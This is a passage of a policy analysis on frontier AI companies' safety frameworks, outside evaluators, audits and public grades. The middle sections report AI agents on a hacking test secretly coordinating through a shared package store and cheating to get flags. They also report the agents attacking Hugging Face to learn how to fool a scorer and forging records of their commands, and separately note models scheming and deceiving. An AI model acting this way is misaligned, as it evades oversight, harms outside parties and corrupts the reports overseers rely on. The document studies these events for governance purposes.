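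In a separate 2025 paper, Sam Coggins and colleagues argue that OpenAI's framework does not guarantee any protection. They examined what the text requires of the company, as opposed to what it encourages or allows, and concluded that it would let OpenAI's chief executive release very dangerous models. The framework does leave the decision to OpenAI's leadership, which "can approve or reject" a staff committee's recommendation on whether safeguards are good enough, while a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds conditions, including that its own safeguards must stay more protective.

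But if a model reaches the framework's Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Critical capabilities create unprecedented dangers, while High capabilities make existing dangers considerably worse. In cybersecurity, a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Leadership could still override or rewrite this requirement, as it could any voluntary policy, but it could hardly do so unnoticed.

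### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

For more than two years Anthropic's policy affected what the company built. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest model would help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, so it activated its ASL-3 protections. These included classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges. Karnofsky, who worked on this, thinks Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy. The classifiers had to work inside the company's products and on its partners' platforms, and they sometimes blocked harmless requests, which annoyed customers. Teams with other priorities cooperated because everyone knew the company had publicly committed to the goal. Karnofsky has a stake in the matter, but his account is detailed, and he doubts that the results were worth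 all the effort.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (24 February 2026) separates what the company will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections. Stronger protections, such as security good enough to stop most attempts by foreign states to steal a model, are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

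Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match them, or if it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors have contained the risk and it has not. In return for the weaker promise, it committed to publishing a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. It must send a report to outside reviewers only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that could greatly speed up research, but it says it wants to make such reviews routine.

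Anthropic (2026) explained that some of its original hopes had failed. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, which would persuade governments and rivals to act. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that they were safe, but the results did not establish that they were dangerous. Slower laboratory trials were out of date by the time they finished. Washington had turned against regulation. No company could meet the highest security standard alone, and the research institute RAND had judged it "currently not possible".

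Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. In the game described earlier, where a company always does better by rushing, this gives a company a reason to want a common rule. But a company that expects to break its promise when the time comes also has a reason to make the argument early. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

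Karnofsky, who led the revision, adds that the old promise put pressure on the people assessing risk. Suppose a company would pay $1 billion to avoid releasing a dangerous model without protection. If crossing a threshold means installing filters for $20 million, the company will install them once it thinks there is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous. If crossing it means a pause that costs $800 million, the company will want to be 80% sure. So the more the required response costs, the less willing a company is to admit that it has crossed the threshold. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements, but he says he felt the pressure.

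His argument is a good reason not to let a company decide whether to pause when it would lose by pausing. Anthropic solved the problem by removing the pause from its policy, but it could instead have given the decision to someone else. Anthropic replies that no suitable outside body exists yet.

Critics and defenders disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Defenders point out that the policy always had an escape clause. But in 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", and Anthropic widened it the following year to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic also wrote in a footnote to the first version that other companies' dangerous models did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose the same risk, which is hard to reconcile with the new policy. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported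 that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples, but he accepts that Anthropic let people believe the policy was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi notes that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made the commitments.

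Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to favour it cautiously, because they would rather Anthropic admit its limits than leave in place a promise it would not honour. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise but not the reports.

In terms of the four levels of adoption, Anthropic had practised the norm when it required moderate sacrifice, then withdrew the most demanding part before anything tested it. Karnofsky, who had helped to invent the policy, had pushed for the change for about a year, so it was not the work of commercial managers who had replaced the idealists.

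### OpenAI's pause of August 2026

In the same essay, Karnofsky predicted that no frontier AI company would significantly slow down on its own because of such a policy. Six months later, OpenAI slowed development of an unreleased model, Astra. On 7 August 2026 the company disclosed that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the slowdown would last until OpenAI had the right safeguards, as its framework required. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, but Astra played no part in the break-in.

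OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many jobs involving Astra were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

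OpenAI named both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for the two-week pause. Immediately after the break-in, before it had reached its conclusion about Astra, it stopped running its frontier models on research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. The Preparedness Framework requires a halt only for a model at the Critical level, but the pause covered the latest models in general. OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The break-in therefore explains the wider pause better than the framework does.

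The framework better explains what happened to Astra. Without a threshold and tests for it, OpenAI might have treated Astra's hacking skill as a selling point. OpenAI also acted on preliminary evidence. But it did less than the framework's wording suggests, slowing Astra's development instead of halting it. By 18 August, some of Astra's training was running under the new security rules, and OpenAI did not say whether those rules amounted to the Critical safeguards that the framework requires before development resumes. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown, and the release made the loss of readable reasoning a public issue.

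This happened just after an embarrassing accident at OpenAI, while politicians were watching. On 10 August a report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), noted that members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A Critical result without a recent accident or political attention would have been a better test of the framework.

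Anthropic's behaviour also suggests that accidents mattered more than written promises. By early September it too had paused some training, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, although it had given up its general promise to pause in February. (On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had also delayed training its next model.)

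### Whether the policies made racing respectable

Some members of the AI safety community opposed these policies from the start because they thought a respectable plan for stopping later would make it easier for a company to carry on now. METR revised its proposal in October 2023 after readers worried that people would take it as a substitute for regulation or an immediate pause. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended the policies in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that they would stop a company when tests showed that it should stop, and that campaigners for a pause had no concrete policy.

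The withdrawal of Anthropic's promise reopened the argument. One LessWrong commenter estimated that around 60% of the community's talent and money had gone into tests and the commitments that depended on them, rather than into asking governments to slow AI down directly. Others thought this too high, and nobody has good figures. One person who had disagreed with the commenter in 2023 conceded that the commenter's view had "aged better than mine". But Karnofsky thought governments would have been still less likely to accept an immediate slowdown, since they had shown little interest in even a conditional one.

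Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, draw a different criticism from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights. Everyone followed the procedures, but each time the shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, until people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies can drift in the same way because they write, apply and enforce their own safety policies under pressure to release models.

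Some changes to Anthropic's policy could be either drift or learning. In 2023, the policy required ASL-3 protections if a model showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive on its own. In 2024, Anthropic decided that the abilities it had described were not dangerous enough to require those protections, and made them a reason for more tests instead. It also lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left its teams too little time for other work. Both explanations are reasonable, but so were many of the explanations at NASA. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters that investigators had documented exceptionally well, and they acknowledge that these cases show how drift works, not how often it leads to failure. Anthropic at least publishes its changes and the reasons for them, whereas Stelling and colleagues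 found that some other companies had weakened their commitments without explanation.

Supporters of the policies can answer that legislators needed something to adopt. Without the companies' frameworks, California might have had no law after the 2024 veto. The law also goes further than the companies' own policies in places. OpenAI's own framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, while the one it wrote to comply with California's law covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. The law also requires companies that never cared for the idea to publish a framework and follow it.

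Yet the law does not make a company keep its most ambitious promises. OpenAI designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document that California can hold it to, but the instruction to halt development at the Critical level is in a different document, the *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic also has a separate document for its legal duties. California forbids companies to mislead the public about how they manage catastrophic risks, which gives the voluntary documents some legal weight. But to weaken even its official framework, a company only has to publish the new version within 30 days and give a reason.

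## Placing outside evaluators inside the companies

A company that writes and applies its own safety policy also holds most of the evidence about whether it follows that policy. Since 2023 a few small organisations have been asking to see that evidence. At first they usually got a few weeks with a model just before its release. In October 2026 six people from METR began working in Anthropic's offices on company laptops, and in November OpenAI agreed to let in staff from four organisations. Evaluators had been preparing for this kind of access for years, but the companies offered it only after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

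### A few weeks before release

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4 in 2023. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested its o3 model. The testers received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as the final candidates for launch. METR had about three weeks with o3, which it considered a short time.

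The companies also reviewed what testers wrote. METR's public evaluation of GPT-5 left out some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the cuts had not changed the evaluation's conclusions or tone. He thought this kind of review was reasonable for a document that was not meant as formal oversight.

Companies did not have to take outside testers' advice. In May 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic released a later version that it said largely fixed the problem. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests, so it is unclear whether Apollo's finding changed its plans.

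METR got more access in early 2026. Anthropic gave it the full text of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work, and METR (2026) judged whether Anthropic had good reasons for withholding some passages from the public. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. Each company decided which of its private information METR could publish.

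Governments also wanted early access. In June 2026 President Trump issued an order on frontier AI, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed (Fortune, 2026). A voluntary framework followed in August, allowing companies to submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*).

Testing a model before release reveals little about what happens inside the company in the meantime. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage, dated 9 July 2026. The day before, agents at OpenAI had set up a secret message board. Some of the agents that used it were running Sol, but most were running a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

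### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July OpenAI had begun running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a string of characters called a flag. The test's designers estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all used the same store of software packages. One agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages there in the names of new folders. Over the next five days roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

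The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and disqualify cheats, so they looked for ways to fool it. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet. The next day hundreds of agents attacked the company's servers, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 had joined by the time Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

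### Three investigators and six days

On 28 July METR published a plan for outside investigations of such incidents. Investigators would establish what the agents did and why, then trace the behaviour to the training that produced it. According to The Decoder, METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months but thought a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. On 29 July METR and OpenAI agreed on a narrower investigation.

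METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They agreed to answer seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, whether they had hidden anything, whether they had worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. The first six closely matched METR's plan, and OpenAI added the last.

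During the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. That search probably overrepresented attackers, so the sample was a poor guide to how many agents took no part. After the team pointed out that its data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. To check this set, the team picked 100 messages at random and searched for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

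The investigators read the agents' unedited reasoning and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the research model behind about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had shut it down.

Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read in six days, so the team gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided about $400,000 of computing for this free, and METR took no payment. Sol was also the model behind the other 5% of the attackers. METR found that it often accepted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively by submitting malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The investigators noticed no outright lies but were not confident they would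 have caught any.

When the attack began, 533 agents were already established on the message board, and over 90% of them soon joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their task. Some had earlier risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others. At least 96 agents, about 7% of those in the transcripts, had run one command while making the record show another. All the forgeries METR found were small tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find.

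The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned repairs would work, all of which matter for preventing another attack. It also excluded a later incident in which agents broke into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited METR to thirty direct extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR said the report noted any cut that mattered to its conclusions.

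METR knew while writing that companies might stop inviting investigators if the experience went badly for OpenAI, and it acknowledged that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stood by its conclusions, but an evaluator that needs another invitation has a reason to be gentle even when nobody asks it to be.

### The promises of September

METR published its report on 26 August, the same week OpenAI released its own (Axios, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). In September Amodei wrote that every frontier AI company should give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. On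 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by promising the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) by the blogger Mowshowitz, also known as thezvi.

By the end of the month six companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports the signing). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the companies at the White House meeting, and adds that officials were considering making the terms binding.

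The attack on Hugging Face best explains why this happened in September. Evaluators had already shown that they could handle secret material, and METR's spring risk report drew on an exercise in which testers worked inside a company. But Anthropic made its promise only after the attack. According to a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), reports of agents exceeding their instructions appeared every week or two from late August and strengthened calls for independent checks.

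The attack does not explain why the companies chose this remedy, since they could have just hired more security engineers. The safety community already had a more ambitious proposal, and METR had the staff to carry it out. METR's plan for investigations came out after the attack and may have been a response to it, but a detailed proposal for auditors with access to companies' secrets had appeared in January. Amodei also had a reason unrelated to Hugging Face. He wanted companies to slow down together and called embedded evaluators the key to verifying that they had. The immediate prompt for OpenAI was a competitor's promise.

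### What had started by December

Anthropic began with Accenture, a consultancy. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team was starting. It also named SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as an evaluator and said Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face.

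OpenAI announced narrower projects with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, would report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work.

| Evaluator and company | People and time | Access | Control over publication |
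|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Three people, six days | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board's records | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people | Internal tools, roughly matching those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic has no veto but can require cuts in narrow, agreed categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November | Six people, four months | Selected models, checkpoints and training records | OpenAI can request cuts to confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
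| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Six weeks | A handful of models and selected internal tests | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

METR is allowed to say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's cuts are justified. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, stresses Apollo's similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI. This matters because Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

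Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the programme fell far short of what the company had promised. Mowshowitz agreed, though he welcomed the choice of evaluators and hoped the pilot would lead to more. Korbak and colleagues had feared something like this in October, when they urged OpenAI, which had dismissed them, to keep Altman's promise. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation.

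The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction in Transluce's agreement. The model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face was internal. If Transluce found another model like it, Transluce could tell the committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that will receive the full report, but not the public.

The White House Accord is a declaration, while Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, OpenAI already practice embedded evaluation. They began very recently, and Apollo's four months will not end before March 2027. We will not know whether either company would keep the practice against its commercial interests unless an evaluator wants to publish something that could delay a launch or drive away customers.

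### Friends, funders and revocable access

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. As evidence of closeness, he quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to withdraw.

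Funding creates more ties. METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment from the companies it assesses. But in 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the non-profit from which METR later separated. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties don't show that METR has softened a finding for Anthropic's sake, but sceptics have only METR's assurance that it hasn't.

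METR is also small, and only six of its staff are working at Anthropic. Money may no longer be the main constraint, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But it needs people who understand frontier models, and the companies are trying to hire the same people.

Amodei's comparison with banks is weakest on the evaluators' authority. Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in voluntarily, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors because it dislikes their report. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

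### Rules for auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) had proposed such rules in January in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can do harm even if it is never sold. Audit findings would lapse when the facts behind them changed.

They describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more private information and take less on trust. At the fourth, which like the third is not yet feasible, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. METR's investigation shows why the level of assurance matters. OpenAI assured the team that nobody had edited the transcripts, and the team saw no sign of editing, but it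 had no access to OpenAI's systems to check.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. OpenAI's November protocols include sections on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods, so at least some of these ideas reached a company within ten months. Five of the coauthors worked at METR or Apollo, which stand to gain if audits become normal, but the rules would also restrict both organizations.

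The paper's other remedies need governments or insurers. A body like the one that oversees American accounting firms would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Governments could require companies that sell them AI to undergo audits and carry insurance for AI risks. A company that needed an audit to win a government contract would find it much harder to send the auditors away. In November Amodei went further and proposed that American law require embedded evaluators.

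## Public grades, audits and competition for recruits

Evaluators need permission to work inside an AI company, but anyone can test a product that is on sale or read what a company publishes. A small group can therefore measure several companies on one scale and publish the results with the companies' names. It cannot force them to improve, so it relies on customers, recruits and journalists to react to a bad result, and on managers to want to avoid that reaction. This seems to have worked for face-analysis software, where researchers tested products before and after naming the companies that sold them. Frontier AI companies have received many more grades, but there is much less evidence that the grades led them to change.

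### Gender Shades

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, tested three products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. About 80% of the faces in one standard set of test photographs were light-skinned, and 86% in another, so she built a more balanced set from pictures of members of parliament. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reported that the products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

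They notified the companies before the results became public, as security researchers do with software flaws. On 19 December 2017 they sent the companies a version of the paper with company names removed, along with the date the results would become public. The New York Times published the results, with the companies' names, on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version of its product 66 days after receiving the paper. Microsoft and Megvii took about six months to release theirs.

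Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study had not named, Amazon and Kairos:

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | August 2018 | Errors on all faces, May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
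| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

All three named companies had improved, while Amazon's product was about as bad for darker-skinned women as IBM's and Megvii's had been a year earlier. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the table can't show that they improved more slowly. Raji and Buolamwini picked Amazon because police used its software, and Kairos because its chief executive had responded publicly to the first study, so the two aren't a random sample either.

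The companies' own statements are better evidence that the audit caused the improvement. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. Kairos knew about the problem and still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women, which fits the idea that companies act faster when newspapers name them alongside a competitor.

The companies gave up very little, because a product that makes fewer mistakes is easier to sell. They also improved mainly at the task Buolamwini had tested. In 2019 a US government laboratory examined 189 algorithms, many of which check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

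IBM's response shows how a company can make its software look better on a test than it is. On its own copy of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found, because it counted only answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. IBM also collected photographs from Flickr, without the consent of the people in them, to train its software on more varied faces.

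### Why companies stopped selling to the police

In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition business, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to police until the United States had a federal law governing its use. Turning customers away is much stronger evidence of a norm than fixing a product.

The audits can't explain why this happened in June 2020, because Amazon went on selling to police for 17 months after Raji and Buolamwini published their results. Police in Minneapolis had killed George Floyd in May, and the protests that followed were among the largest in American history. The American Civil Liberties Union had been campaigning against Amazon's sales to police for two years. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville had restricted or banned the technology, and members of Congress had introduced several bills.

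The people applying this pressure did draw arguments from the audits. Civil rights groups, Amazon shareholders and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited *Gender Shades* in letters. Without it, they would still have objected to police surveillance, but with less evidence that the software was inaccurate.

### Report cards for frontier AI companies

Zach Stein-Perlman launched the website AI Lab Watch in 2024 and did most of the work himself. He listed actions that companies could take to prevent a catastrophe, gave each a weight and scored the companies on what they had made public. He gave no company more than 5% for preparing to protect its models from the most capable attackers. He had doubts about the scores, and wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he saw the site mostly as a collection of information. He wrote in the newsletter *AI Lab Watch* that xAI did not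 reply when he called its safety framework "dreadful". He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, and no company is known to have changed a practice because of it.

The Future of Life Institute has more staff and gets more attention from the press. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) aims at "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". For each edition the staff collect public documents and send the companies a questionnaire. A panel of academics and campaigners then grades each company from A to F in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The panellists decide for themselves how much weight each piece of evidence deserves, and the Institute averages their grades. A perfect record would earn about 4 points:

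| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 |

Seven of the eight companies graded in both editions scored lower the second time. Changes to the Index may explain part of the fall, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and one new panellist. But the table provides no evidence that the grades were leading the industry to improve.

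xAI had seemed to respond at first. By December 2025 it had disclosed more about how it assessed risks and had formalised its safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute. In 2026 it failed to return the questionnaire, for the first time since the first edition, and its score nearly halved. A bad grade matters little to a company that doesn't mind what the graders think, or whose customers and recruits don't.

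A grade that combines many things can also hide a change in the most important one. Panellists complained in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their promises to pause, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) made this its headline. One panellist wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet the panel raised its grade for Anthropic's framework from C+ to B−, and the company's overall score fell by only 0.01. The new framework was detailed and provided for outside reviews, which presumably made up for the lost promise. A manager who looked only at the grades would conclude that dropping the promise had not hurt Anthropic.

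The Institute relies mainly on what companies publish and can't check whether it is true, so an open company may score better than a secretive one that is equally careful. The Institute also campaigns, so a company that dislikes its grade can dismiss the Institute as an opponent. In 2025 it organised a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed that call.

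### A whistleblowing policy and a missing report

Anthropic's publication of a whistleblowing policy is the change that the Index is most likely to have helped cause. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to publish its full policy "to match OpenAI's", as one of several ways to raise its score with modest effort. The same month AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, began a campaign for all the major companies to publish theirs. More than 35 people and groups signed its appeal, *Call on AI Companies*, which cited the Index. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, answered with a cease-and-desist letter. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that autumn that it planned to publish more, and by June 2026 it had published a policy.

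Anthropic did what the graders had asked, and the timing is consistent with their having influenced it. But AIWI was asking for the same thing, and in September 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers. The law doesn't require developers to publish their reporting policies, so it explains less of what Anthropic did than AIWI's request does.

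The change was also small. Of the nine companies in the Index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, and OpenAI did so after an outcry in 2024 over agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising it. Google DeepMind and Meta told the graders about their policies but did not publish them. Even the highest-scoring companies got zero or close to it on how they would investigate a report. The panel found Meta's written policy reasonable, but the company was enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

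Companies also seem more willing to disclose information when a grader asks them directly. Researchers at Stanford have graded AI developers on 100 indicators of transparency since 2023. In 2024 they began asking companies to submit reports, and the average score rose from 37 to 58, largely because companies revealed information they had not published before. The average fell to about 40 in the next edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers had made several indicators harder and added companies, so the two averages are not directly comparable, but the greater disclosure did not become standard practice across the industry.

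Other campaigns concern a single missing document. Companies usually publish a model card, which describes the model and its safety tests, when they release a model. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, according to the wiki page *Lab Behavior & Industry*. Google called the release experimental. After researchers and journalists complained, it published a short card about three weeks later, but critics objected that it contained little about dangerous capabilities. That August, 60 British politicians signed a letter organised by PauseAI accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

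The complaints may have led Google to publish the card sooner, though it could have been planning to publish it anyway. By October 2026 Google was publishing much more, including the report on Gemini 4 Argon in which it disclosed its accidental penalty on written reasoning. But by then California required a public report with each new frontier model, and signatories of the EU's code had to send the AI Office a report too. So it is hard to credit the campaigners with Google's later reports, except insofar as they helped make such reports a legal requirement.

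### Measuring what the models do

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan took an approach closer to that of *Gender Shades*, launching a public tracker based on its own tests of AI agents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that models whose weights anyone can download did worst. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's results ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a buyer would learn little from a single grade for the whole company.

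A company can't improve such a score by writing a better policy, but it could train its models to behave well in scenarios like Gray Swan's without making them more honest elsewhere. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter joined the board of OpenAI, the top-ranked company, in 2024. No company is known to have changed a model in response to the tracker, but it is only days old. Gray Swan could find out whether publicity makes a difference by keeping some models' results private and retesting all the models in six months. Raji and Buolamwini could not test this because they had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos.

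### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders hoped the company itself could put pressure on its rivals, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic shows that a careful practice is possible, and its rivals copy it to avoid losing staff, customers or good publicity. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that he encourages this by asking the many recruits who join because of some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in the practice.

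Amodei is well placed to know what recruits tell him, but he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. He doesn't name the practices or the companies when he makes the claim, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. Better evidence would come from rival companies, such as a recruiter's account or an internal memo that attributed a new policy to the loss of candidates.

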